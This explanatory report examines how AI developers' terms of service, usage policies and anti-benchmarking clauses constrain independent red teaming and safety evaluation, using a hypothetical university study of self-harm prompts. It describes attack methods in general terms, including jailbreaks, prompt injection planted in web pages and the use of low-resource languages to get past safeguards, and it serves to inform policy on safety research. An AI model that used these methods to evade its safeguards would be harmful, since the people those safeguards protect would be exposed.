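# How License Terms and Usage Policies Limit Independent Safety Evaluation of AI Models

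## Independent evaluation and the documents that govern it

Independent evaluation of an AI model is testing by people whom the model's developer neither employs nor directs. They may be academics, security researchers, journalists or artists, and they look for dangerous or faulty behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or an image generator copying copyrighted artwork. Much of the work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. Red teamers often use a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Because developers control access to most leading models, outsiders usually test under a contract that the developer wrote.

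### What outsiders add

Developers test their own models, and some also invite selected outsiders to help test them before release. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes both from independent external testing of systems that the public already uses. A company chooses the questions and decides which results to publish when it tests in-house, and it still chooses the testers when it commissions a test. Independent evaluators can investigate questions that the company would prefer to avoid.

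The case for independent testing starts with the difficulty of checking what a company says about itself. According to Longpre and colleagues, no leading developer in early 2024 published evaluations of its safeguards that others could reproduce. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, described the same problem, with developers advertising internal red-teaming results that neither governments nor researchers could validate. Inviting outside testers only partly solves this, because an auditor the company picks has a reason to stay in its favor. In-house teams may also be too small and too alike to anticipate how people around the world will use a product.

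Outsiders have found such problems. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported weaknesses in models' safeguards involving low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. A team that works mainly in English could easily miss these weaknesses. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. Both findings concern products already in public use.

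These examples should be read with some caution. Outsiders made the flaws public, but a developer may have already known of some of them, and outsiders can't check because internal results are unpublished. The advocates are also interested parties. Longpre and colleagues test models themselves and want protection for doing so, and all six people who wrote the Stanford brief also worked on the earlier paper, so the two documents should count as one source. Still, several of the companies have accepted the principle of outside evaluation. In July 2023 they pledged at the White House, as Stanford HAI recounts, to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities".

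### Why a hosted model gives its developer unusual control

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and users reach it over the internet. Longpre and colleagues contrast prominent AI models with search engines, which anyone can query without an account, and social media, where researchers can read many posts without asking the platform. Prominent AI models require an account, and only the person who asked sees the answer. An outside tester therefore cannot study a model's harmful outputs by observing what other people receive, and has to request them from their own account. The developer can end the research by closing that account.

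The developer can also watch the testing. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, staff run "detection and monitoring" and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user they suspect of a violation. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users of ChatGPT, let the company use what people type and receive to enforce its rules. A developer can fairly be said to see every query a tester sends it directly, but it may not see those sent through a cloud company. For customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service, Anthropic (2024) specified that it would receive usage data, such as the volume of queries, but not their content.

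A developer can also change a hosted model in the middle of a study, which makes results hard to repeat. When a request fails, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined, or the website cut off the response. Open-weight models avoid these problems because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues observed that much of the outside research they knew of used Meta's Llama 2 because researchers could test it locally and had no account to lose. But the most capable models are usually hosted, and findings from open-weight models may not apply to them.

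### The stack of documents

OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, including some unrelated to testing, such as those on British tax and advertising credits. An evaluator needs to know five kinds of document.

**Terms of service** are the contract a user accepts to use a hosted product. Using the service is enough to accept both OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Businesses and developers get a different contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when a customer first consents electronically or gains access, whichever comes earlier. OpenAI treats a click on "I agree", an accepted order or use of the service as agreement to its Services Agreement.

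Whether consumer or commercial terms apply depends on the product, not on who is using it. A doctoral student who runs a thousand test questions through a script will normally use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to a model. That makes the student a commercial customer. Anthropic's consumer terms bar automated access unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. The same tool can also fall under either set of terms. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code, its programming assistant, when someone uses it through an individual subscription, and its commercial terms when the same person connects through the API.

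**The usage policy**, or acceptable-use policy, lists allowed and forbidden uses. Users seldom accept it separately. Instead, the terms of service incorporate it by reference, which means they make it part of the contract by naming it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI do this in their commercial terms. Longpre and colleagues explain that anyone who breaks the usage policy therefore also breaks the terms of service, and the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. The policy can also apply to people who have never dealt with the developer. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including the customers of other companies that have built Claude into theirs, so it may cover a journalist who probes a shop's chatbot without knowing whose model it uses.

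When a developer lets others download a model's weights, a **model license** replaces the terms of service and sets the conditions for downloading and using the model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman surveyed 30 developers in 2024 and found that 12 openly released the weights of their main models. Some wrote use restrictions into the license itself, as Meta did for Llama 2 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates did for Falcon 180B. Other developers attach no such restrictions. One reason, according to Klyman, is that restrictions on a research model could deter the red teaming its developers want.

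**A vulnerability disclosure policy** contains a company's rules for how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. Nobody has to accept it to use a product. A researcher opts in by following it, and in return the company usually promises not to sue. Companies adopted these policies from computer security, and their scope often still reflects that origin. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical faults in the company's websites and applications, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic does invite reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but that invitation is not permission to look for them. OpenAI went further in a 2024 version of its rules for paying outsiders who report flaws, extending its legal protection to research on model behavior that followed those rules.

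The last kind of document is the **individually signed agreement**, in which large customers, governments and selected evaluators may negotiate their own terms. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to adapt its use restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

When the documents conflict, the more specific one tends to prevail. In a 2025 version of its Services Agreement for business customers, OpenAI ranks the order form, which records the particular purchase, first, followed by the terms for the specific service, the general agreement, and the company's policies. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, found that OpenAI's Service Terms still ranked above the agreement in October 2026 (*Service Terms Control Over Agreement*, 2026). Anthropic's consumer terms likewise let supplemental terms for a service override the general ones.

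The usage policy covers testing in the most detail but ranks lowest in OpenAI's order of precedence. A customer with enough bargaining power could therefore have a prohibition lifted in a signed order form, and the public might not learn of it. Klyman points out that such private contracts can leave regulators believing that the published policy describes how everyone may use a model.

An ordinary tester has much less contractual protection. Anthropic's commercial terms supersede all other understandings about the service, and only the company's own updates or a document signed by both sides can amend them. The company also doesn't waive a clause by failing to enforce it, so a researcher who has run forbidden tests for two years without objection from the company has gained no contractual right to continue. The terms can also change during a study. Most of OpenAI's later updates don't apply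 to order forms signed by both sides, but a customer who ordered through a web page accepts an update by continuing to use the service.

### Good-faith research, and the same prompt from two senders

Nearly every proposal to protect testers depends on the idea of good-faith research, and the usual definition comes from computer security. A 2022 US Justice Department policy on prosecuting computer crime, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, defined good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use the resulting information "primarily to promote security or safety". Because the definition itself uses the term "good-faith", its meaning comes mostly from these conditions on how researchers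 work and use what they find.

Security flaws are defined fairly narrowly. OpenAI, for example, limits its policy on security vulnerabilities to faults that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, and excludes jailbreaks. A chatbot that gives a teenager advice on self-harm has no such fault, because nobody has broken into the system. Longpre and colleagues therefore widened the definition to include eliciting any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, has since written its own definition of "Good Faith AI Research", modeled on the Justice Department's. The accompanying statement, which HackerOne offers to clients alongside an older one for security research, covers unintended outputs and safety bypasses.

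The wider definition is awkward because what it covers depends on each company's policy. When Klyman compared the 30 developers in 2024, Meta and Mistral explicitly prohibited content about eating disorders and most others did not. The same question about extreme dieting would have counted as a safety test of one company's model and as ordinary use of another's.

More seriously, the definition makes the forbidden uses the things that researchers need to test. To learn whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and may use the same words as a person who wants the weapon. Anthropic's policy prohibits both of them from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The same policy expressly permits authorized security research on computer systems, but its sentence on jailbreaking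 has no equivalent exception for research, so researchers can only ask for authorization first.

Companies have a good reason to write the rule this way, because they can see a prompt but not its purpose, and anyone could claim an exemption for researchers. Longpre and colleagues concede that the hard part of their own proposal is telling researchers from malicious users without burdening the developer much. Yet the rule is likely to deter researchers more than criminals, who have little reason to respect a contract. An academic who breaks it could face trouble with an employer, be identified from the published paper, and lose an account that other projects depend on. Klyman notes that use restrictions can dissuade people even without enforcement, because most users mean no harm and tend to follow clear rules, a description that also fits good-faith testers.

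Prior authorization removes the legal doubt but makes testing somewhat less independent, since the developer decides who may test. Longpre and colleagues instead favor judging testers' conduct afterwards, by whether they reported the flaw promptly, kept dangerous details private and avoided harm to other users. However, a developer that sees an alarming prompt has to decide whether to suspend the account before most of that conduct has taken place.

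## Anti-benchmarking clauses, from databases to AI services

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare products. Some software contracts contain an anti-benchmarking clause, which forbids measuring the product's performance, or publishing the measurements, without the vendor's consent. Many programmers call it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose tests embarrassed database companies in the early 1980s. Such clauses are decades older than commercial chatbots, and some AI services now have them too.

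### The Wisconsin benchmark

In *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill (1983) timed several database systems on the same queries and identified the products by name. They generated artificial data to control how many records each query returned. Oracle's system did badly, taking 194.2 seconds to find 100 records in a table of 10,000 without an index, while the commercial version of INGRES took 38.4 seconds and IBM's SQL/DS took 15.1.

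The conditions were not quite equal. The team tried to give Oracle a megabyte of memory for holding data, but it wouldn't run reliably with that much, so they cut it to about 50 kilobytes. When they ran INGRES with a similarly small amount, they found almost no difference. They also reasoned that extra memory could hardly help the simplest queries, which read each part of the table only once. They concluded that Oracle had "serious performance problems", but warned that their figures reflected performance at the time and that later releases would perform differently. The Oracle figures come from the university's longer technical report, as the conference paper by Bitton and colleagues compares only INGRES and a machine called the IDM 500.

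Oracle's reaction is known mostly from DeWitt himself. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a later history of the project, he wrote that the head of a company, neither of which he named, repeatedly complained to his department chairman about unfair treatment. He gave a more dramatic account in Dyck (2002), *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, in which Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the chairman and said "You have to fire this guy". Computerworld also reported the attempted firing as DeWitt's claim. Both reports therefore rely on DeWitt's memory of a call that his chairman answered. There is even less support for the story that Ellison then stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates, which the blog post *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats only as a rumor.

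The history of the clause is also incomplete. DeWitt and Levine wrote in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (2008) that the Wisconsin benchmark led every database vendor except IBM to add a "no benchmarking allowed" clause. The usual story is that Oracle did so first, on Ellison's orders. Olsson and Xin repeat that story from Wikipedia in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, but neither they nor Dyck reproduces Oracle's original wording. It seems safe to say that the benchmark prompted the clauses, but exactly when Oracle adopted one and what it covered are less certain.

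According to DeWitt and Levine, the clauses meant that public benchmark results had to come from the vendors. In 1988 the industry set up the Transaction Processing Performance Council to agree on rules for testing and publication. The council initially recommended independent audits but didn't require them until 1993.

### What the clauses forbid

A recent Oracle clause is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it restricts publishing benchmark results but allows customers to run the tests. Under DLT Solutions' *Oracle End User License Agreement*, an October 2025 contract from a company that resells Oracle products to the US government, customers may not "publish any results of benchmark tests" without Oracle's prior written consent. The agreement also gives customers who order trial software 30 days to evaluate it.

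The clause also applies to every customer, including a government agency that has no competing product, and to good results as well as bad ones. Only Oracle, not the reseller, can consent, and the clause sets no deadline or standard for Oracle's decision. A customer can't easily avoid the restriction by hiring a testing firm, because the agreement makes customers responsible for their contractors' compliance.

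Other vendors have gone further and banned benchmarking itself. An older Salesforce agreement, quoted in the blog post about Oracle, prohibited customers from accessing the service to monitor its "availability, performance or functionality", or for any other benchmarking purpose. A customer could breach that agreement without sharing any results.

A reciprocal clause permits testing on the condition that the tester allows the same in return. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes one from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers covered by the clause agreed that AWS could test their products and disclose the results "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their own terms. Databricks, the data company where Olsson and Xin worked, adopted a similar rule in 2021. If a competitor tests Databricks, or has someone else do it, the rule cancels any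 clause that would stop Databricks from testing the competitor and naming it. An academic with no product gives up nothing under such a rule, but only Databricks, not the academic, gains the right to publish tests of the competitor's product.

An IBM license quoted in the same blog post let customers publish results without IBM's approval if they disclosed their complete method, used the latest updates and followed IBM's advice on tuning the software. Google's clause for Cloud Spanner, its hosted database, required customers to get written consent and to give Google the information necessary to replicate the test, according to *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum.

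Of these, IBM's conditions suit academic work best, because researchers normally publish their methods anyway. But a safety researcher who finds a working jailbreak may want to publish how often it succeeds while keeping the prompt private, and a rule that requires publishing the complete method would prevent that. A clause written for AI models would need to let researchers share sensitive details only with the developer.

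### New York's case against Network Associates

The best-known court ruling on these clauses concerned security software. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus products, printed a notice on its disks and download page that barred customers from disclosing benchmark results "to any third party" without written approval, or publishing reviews without consent. The restriction was broader than Oracle's recent wording, since even a private warning to another customer would have counted as disclosure.

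According to the court's opinion in *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates* (published by FindLaw), an online magazine asked in 1999 to include Network Associates' Gauntlet firewall in a comparison of six products. The company apparently refused, but the magazine published its review anyway. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting the restriction in its license. New York's attorney general investigated and sued. The company replied that it had never enforced the clause and had already dropped it, but the attorney general produced a license from September 2001 that still restricted the publication of benchmark results.

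Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state in January 2003 because of how the company had presented the restriction. The company put it under the words "rules and regulations", in a notice that also told customers to read the license agreement. In that agreement, the company claimed to have included all the terms between the parties, but none of them limited reviews. A customer who read both could reasonably think that the limit came from some law or outside authority. Under New York law, the state had to show only that the wording could deceive people, not that it had misled a customer.

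The judge barred the company from selling software with that text and ordered it to count the copies it had sold, so that the court could decide on penalties later. The order still allowed Network Associates to write a new restriction if it gave the attorney general 30 days' notice.

The decision is therefore a weak precedent against anti-benchmarking clauses in general. It came from New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court, and the company said it would appeal. The lawyers Richard Raysman and Peter Brown, in FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), point out that the judge did not declare such terms unenforceable in themselves. A vendor that states the restriction openly in its license, as Oracle does, avoids most of what made this clause deceptive. At the time, Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* called the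 clauses a major impediment to database research and said that several researchers had considered a challenge but none had brought one.

### Whether the Consumer Review Fairness Act applies

A US federal law, the *Consumer Review Fairness Act* of 2016, offers a more direct argument. It voids contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing what they buy. In *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, the law firm ZwillGen connects the act to a 2015 Senate hearing on companies that suppressed honest reviews. Congress was thinking mainly of consumers, but the act's definition of a protected communication includes a "performance assessment" and "other similar analysis", which easily covers a published benchmark.

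It is harder to determine which parties and contracts the Act covers. It applies only to form contracts, which it defines as contracts with standardized terms that a seller imposes on an individual "without a meaningful opportunity" to negotiate. In *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting*, Mitchell (2021), a lawyer, examined how the Act applies to DeWitt clauses. He concluded that it doesn't cover negotiated licenses, which include nearly all large corporate deals. He suspected that it does cover clauses in consumer and self-service software, but was unsure whether the word "individual" excludes all contracts between businesses.

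On that reading, a doctoral student who opens an account in her own name and accepts the standard terms has a good argument. Her university has a weaker one if it holds the account, and probably none if it negotiated the contract. The Act also may not cover free accounts, because it refers to contracts that a company uses in selling or leasing goods or services.

The Act protects communication, so it plainly applies to a clause like Oracle's, which bans publishing test results, when an individual has accepted it on standard terms. A company that bans the test itself could argue that it is restricting access to its service rather than anyone's speech. A court might reject that argument as an evasion, but the text of the Act doesn't settle the question.

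Where the Act applies, it is fairly strong. A prohibited term is void from the start, and merely offering a contract that contains one is unlawful. The FTC (the federal consumer protection agency) and state authorities can act even if the company never enforces the term. A contract may still prohibit people from disclosing trade secrets or submitting content that is "clearly false or misleading", which addresses part of vendors' concern about bad tests.

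### The vendors' defense

Vendors say they want to protect buyers from misleading results. Network Associates told eWEEK that reviewers had tested old versions of its products, and described its clause as a "communications tool" for getting reviewers to talk to the company first. Raysman and Brown report that vendors also worry about misleading information from competitors, who have a reason to configure a rival's product badly.

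These worries are reasonable. Even DeWitt, who was trying to be fair, had trouble getting Oracle to run with the memory he wanted. DeWitt and Levine add that customers almost never match the performance figures that vendors publish. One explanation is that customers can't tune the software as well as its makers can, which supports the vendors' complaint. The other is that vendors run special versions built to do well on the test, which would make outside testing even more necessary.

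Still, a right to withhold consent is a poor way to prevent flawed tests, because the vendor can just as easily use it to block sound ones. Vendors can use milder wording, as Network Associates did when it replaced its clause with a request that testers contact the company before testing and check that they had the current version. IBM's conditions also deal with most configuration problems.

Open comparison also seems to have improved the products. DeWitt recalled that vendors had to fix the weaknesses his benchmark exposed, and that the large differences between products in 1983 gradually disappeared. He thought naming the products was essential because vendors could have ignored an anonymous comparison. Olsson and Xin note that, under anti-benchmarking clauses, research papers often replace a commercial system's name with a label such as "DBMS-X", which is of little use to someone deciding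 what to buy.

Databricks had its own anti-benchmarking clause until 2021. Olsson and Xin explained that the company had included it because everyone else did, but now thought customers should be able to see transparent comparisons, even ones in which Databricks did poorly. The company had just set an official record on a standard database test, so openness suited its marketing. SingleStore, another database company, announced the same change in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking*. Commercial motives don't make the argument for transparency wrong, but they suggest a company with poor results may not drop its clause.

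### Clauses in AI terms

At least two AI services have restrictions of this kind. Luma AI, which makes video generation tools, prohibits users from publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to a May 2026 version of its terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026). ConductAtlas reproduces only that phrase, so it is unclear whether users can publish with permission. On its face, the phrase restricts publication but not private testing.

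Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models on its own computers for customers, restricts the testing itself. Its July 2026 terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, forbid using the service "for benchmarking or competitive analysis". ConductAtlas' automated summary describes this as a ban on benchmarking for competitive purposes, but the wording can equally be read to forbid all benchmarking, including by universities. The terms also prohibit use "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage", which could describe almost any unflattering study. Researchers can test an open-weight model elsewhere, but they have to use Fireworks AI's service to find out whether the company has altered the model or added filters.

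ConductAtlas does not show how common anti-benchmarking clauses are. It reports the "clause type" of Luma AI's restriction on 281 of 352 platforms, but that type evidently covers many kinds of restriction on users, since its examples include a Tinder rule against displaying phone numbers.

As of November 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms, its main contract for businesses and developers, did not forbid customers to benchmark its models or publish the results. The use restrictions cover building competing products, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, and helping others do these things. The terms also give customers ownership of the model's outputs, so a researcher who quotes them in a paper is publishing her own material as far as Anthropic is concerned. Anthropic's usage policy still limits how she can obtain some outputs, notably by banning unauthorized jailbreaking.

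OpenAI's *Education Terms* list seven examples of forbidden conduct. Benchmarking is not among them, but extracting output "automatically or programmatically" is, and anyone running a large benchmark would do that. A company can therefore make systematic testing risky without mentioning it. Under this list, a researcher who sends 10,000 questions by script would have much more to worry about than a teacher who types a dozen by hand and publishes the answers.

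Cloud services add their own terms. Design Arena, a site that ranks AI models, links to the terms of 17 providers on its *Model Provider Terms of Service* page. The link for Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing AI models, leads to the AWS service terms, which contained the reciprocal benchmarking clause in 2020. A site that ranks many models has to consider each provider's contract, and a single clause like Luma AI's could leave a gap in the ranking.

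### When a safety score counts as a benchmark

Suppose a researcher sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to five models and publishes the share that each one refuses. This is a benchmark in the ordinary sense, with fixed tasks, a numerical result and a comparison between products, and AI researchers call such tests benchmarks too. A clause with Oracle's wording in an AI company's terms would probably cover the score.

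The researcher could reply that these clauses grew out of speed tests, and that "performance" means how fast or reliably a product works, not whether it is safe. This argument is more convincing for a database than for a chatbot. Developers describe refusing dangerous requests as one of their models' functions, so a refusal rate measures how well the product performs it.

Few people would call a report of a single failure a benchmark. If a journalist publishes one conversation in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the report has no fixed set of tasks and no score. It might still count as "performance information" under Luma AI's broader wording. Reporting the failure privately to the developer would not breach a ban on publication, but under terms like those of Fireworks AI, the testing that revealed it might already have been a breach.

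A company takes a legal risk in the United States if it reads an anti-benchmarking clause broadly enough to cover safety scores. If it argues that a safety score is information about its product's performance, it would struggle to deny that the score is a "performance assessment" under the Consumer Review Fairness Act. That argument would help a researcher who accepted standard terms as an individual show that the clause is void.

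## What the terms of hosted AI models forbid

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a chatbot gives people instructions for self-harm. The team uses a script to send the chatbot 10,000 prompts in several languages, and publishes the share that produced instructions. It then uses the answers to train a classifier that others can use to detect such instructions automatically. This is fairly ordinary academic work, but almost every step conflicts with some clause in Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms. Some of these clauses apply only to the company's app, under its consumer terms, and others only to its API, under its commercial terms.

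### Asking for forbidden content

The team's first problem is that sending its prompts may itself violate Anthropic's usage policy. The current policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, prohibits using Claude to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and its first example is "soliciting methods". The rule therefore covers the request, whatever Claude answers. On a literal reading, the team breaks it 10,000 times even if Claude refuses every prompt. The rules on eating disorders and sexual content also mention requests, so testing either topic raises the same problem.

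The team could reply that soliciting methods violates the policy only when someone means to promote or facilitate self-harm. That reading is reasonable, but the policy has no exception for testers to support it. Anthropic does acknowledge that triggering one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a long record of refusals would not prove that the team broke the policy.

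The team has a better argument that OpenAI allows its test. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, prohibit "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" but don't mention requests for such content. A test doesn't promote self-harm, and it doesn't seem to facilitate it if the researchers keep the model's instructions to themselves.

Scoring the answers is less risky than producing them. According to Klyman, content rules generally cover prompts that ask a model to generate harmful text, and models will classify such text when asked. The team could therefore probably use a chatbot to judge whether another model's answer contains instructions.

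### Bypassing safeguards

Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails without authorization. One method it lists is "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", with jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page) as examples. The ban covers most red teaming, including tests of whether an AI agent obeys malicious text it finds online.

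Whether Anthropic's ban on intentionally bypassing safeguards applies to the university team depends on what the team intended. Someone who asks a plain question in Portuguese isn't obviously bypassing anything. But if the team picked certain languages because earlier research had found weak safeguards there, Anthropic could call that an intentional bypass. If two teams sent identical prompts, Anthropic could treat them differently because one team's research proposal gave that reason for its choice of languages.

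The consumer terms are even stricter. Anthropic's forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", with no reference to intention or authorization. A September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, its consumer contract for European users, prohibited bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations".

Anthropic's exception for authorized security research applies only to the section on breaking into computers, because it begins "This section does not prohibit". The section on surveillance has its own exceptions, including one for journalism, but the section on self-harm has none. It is unclear how a psychologist would get Anthropic's permission to test Claude's safeguards, since the application programs named in the policy cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

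### Scripts and multiple accounts

Anthropic's consumer terms bar automated access to the app, but a script is allowed through the API. OpenAI likewise bars consumers from "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibited extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs", so a script that uses the API in the normal way is allowed.

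Switching to the API solves the legal problem but changes what the team is testing. A person in distress is more likely to use the app, which can behave differently from the API. For example, Claude can end an abusive conversation in Claude.ai and Claude Code, and Anthropic describes this feature only for those products. To test the app within the rules, the researchers would have to type the prompts by hand. At one prompt a minute, 10,000 prompts would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

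Researchers who divide the work of typing prompts face further restrictions. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to share an account, so each researcher needs a separate one. But the usage policy forbids creating multiple accounts to generate "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate our Usage Policy". If the prompts already violate the policy, spreading them over several accounts may well be a second violation. Collaborators abroad may be unable to help, because Anthropic allows access only from countries on its list of supported regions.

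Account rules also affect studies that use only permitted questions. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot treats teenagers differently from adults might open several accounts with invented ages. Anthropic's rule on multiple accounts wouldn't prohibit this if the questions were harmless and sent openly, but its consumer terms require "correct, current, and complete" account information, so inventing an age would violate them.

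The consumer terms can also make the test less reliable for later models. Users can opt out of letting Anthropic train on their conversations, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review. Thousands of questions about self-harm seem likely to be flagged. If Anthropic trains on them, its next model may do better on the team's prompts without being any safer on other questions.

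### Reverse engineering

Suppose the chatbot fails more often in one language, and the team wants to know why. The model itself may be less cautious in that language, or a separate filter may not recognize the words. To find out, the team would have to study how the service works internally, which the companies restrict as reverse engineering. The same restrictions can affect attempts to learn a chatbot's hidden instructions or to check whether a company has quietly replaced one model with another.

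The reverse-engineering clause in Anthropic's consumer terms seems to be written for ordinary software. It forbids people to decompile or reverse engineer the services, "or otherwise reduce our Services to human-readable form", which comparing failure rates across languages doesn't do. OpenAI's clause fits AI research much better because it prohibits attempts to discover the "underlying components of our Services, including our models, algorithms, or systems", and a study designed to locate a filter looks a lot like an attempt to discover a component.

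Both consumer contracts make an exception where the law doesn't allow such a restriction, but neither makes one for research. For business customers, clause D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial terms* prohibits attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The clause doesn't define reverse engineering, so it is unclear whether inferring a filter's existence from a model's answers would count.

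### Training on outputs

Companies mainly want to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs and so copies some of its abilities. The university's classifier only detects whether a passage contains self-harm instructions, and it can't hold a conversation or write anything.

A team that wants to train a self-harm classifier on the outputs of Anthropic's models needs Anthropic's permission. The commercial terms only prohibit training "competing AI models", which a self-harm classifier plainly isn't. But the usage policy, which is part of the same contract, prohibits using outputs "to train an AI model" of any kind without prior authorization. The consumer terms are confusing. They ban developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could mean that Anthropic treats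 every trained model as a competitor. The usage policy also applies to consumers, so the team would need permission even if that clause covers only models that compete with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit only models that "compete with OpenAI". A classifier that detects harmful text is probably allowed, but OpenAI offers its own moderation tools and could argue that the classifier competes with them.

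OpenAI's business terms let customers use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute the models or make them commercially available to third parties. A research team can therefore build a classifier and use it in its own lab. It can't put the classifier online with its paper, even for free, so other researchers can't check or use it.

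Publishing the 10,000 answers as a dataset carries a further risk under Anthropic's commercial terms. Customers may not "support any third party's attempt" to train a competing model, and anyone can download a public dataset. A cautious university lawyer could advise the team to keep the answers private, even though a court might well decide that support means more than making data available. Nobody outside the team could then verify the failure rates.

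### Publishing the results, and who pays

Neither of Anthropic's contracts has an anti-benchmarking clause, but the consumer terms have a broad rule that could serve a similar purpose. It bars users from conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes the company, or anyone else, to "any liability, damages, or detriment of any type, including reputational harms".

A published failure rate for self-harm prompts could hurt a company's reputation, and the rule has no exception for true findings. The rule depends on what Anthropic reasonably believes, so the company wouldn't have to show that anyone had thought less of it. The team could argue that the rule was meant for misuse of the service, not for research papers. The use restrictions in clause D.4 of the commercial terms have no equivalent rule, which is another reason to use the API.

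Breaking the consumer terms may also weaken the team's claim to its own data. Anthropic assigns its rights in Claude's outputs to the user "subject to your compliance with our Terms". A team that ran a forbidden script hasn't complied, so it may not have received those rights. It is unclear how much this matters, because Anthropic assigns only the rights it has, "if any".

An indemnity clause, under which one party promises to cover the other's losses, can make a test expensive even though it doesn't forbid it. Users of Anthropic's consumer service agree to cover the company's losses, including reasonable legal fees, that arise from their use of the service or from a breach or "alleged breach" of the terms. If someone sued Anthropic over material in a research paper, the researchers who accepted the terms could have to pay the company's lawyers. Anthropic limits its own liability to $100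 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater.

Meta's Llama licenses also contain an indemnity, which Klyman quotes as covering "any claim by any third party" connected with the user's use or distribution of the models. Anthropic's wording isn't limited to third-party claims, so it appears broader.

For the university team, the clauses work out roughly as follows.

| Step | Consumer terms | Commercial terms |
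|---|---|---|
| Sending 10,000 prompts by script | Breach at Anthropic and OpenAI | Allowed through the API at both |
| Asking for self-harm instructions | Breach at Anthropic on a literal reading; arguable at OpenAI | Same, because the usage policy still applies |
| Choosing languages for their weak safeguards | Probably a breach at both | Probably a breach at Anthropic without prior authorization |
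| Publishing the failure rates | Anthropic's "reputational harms" clause might apply | Not among Anthropic's use restrictions |
| Training the classifier for use in the lab | Breach at Anthropic without prior authorization; probably allowed at OpenAI | Breach at Anthropic without prior authorization; allowed at OpenAI |
| Releasing the classifier | Same as for use in the lab | Breach at OpenAI too |

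### The ban on cruelty toward models

The November 2026 policy also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This could worry researchers who study how a chatbot responds to prolonged hostility, such as whether it gives in to a user who insults it for an hour. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ban is for "extreme cases" with "no discernible purpose" and doesn't cover "model testing and research".

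That is the clearest research exception for testing Claude itself, but Anthropic put it in the announcement, not the policy. A business customer can't safely rely on an announcement, because the commercial terms supersede other understandings about the service. In practice, the word "needless" probably protects researchers well enough, since a test has a purpose. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't set a precise threshold for when repeated behavior becomes cruelty.

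Enforcement could still interfere with a study. Anthropic's main response to cruelty is to let Claude end the conversation, and a test of hour-long hostility would produce little data if Claude ended it after ten minutes. The self-harm study should be less affected, because when Anthropic introduced the feature in 2025, it specified that Claude should not end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm.

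Some of the most troubling experiments fall outside the policy. SmarterArticles describes a project called the AI Torture Chamber, which altered models' internal activity to push them into states resembling suffering. The project used only open-weight models, not Claude.

### How providers compare

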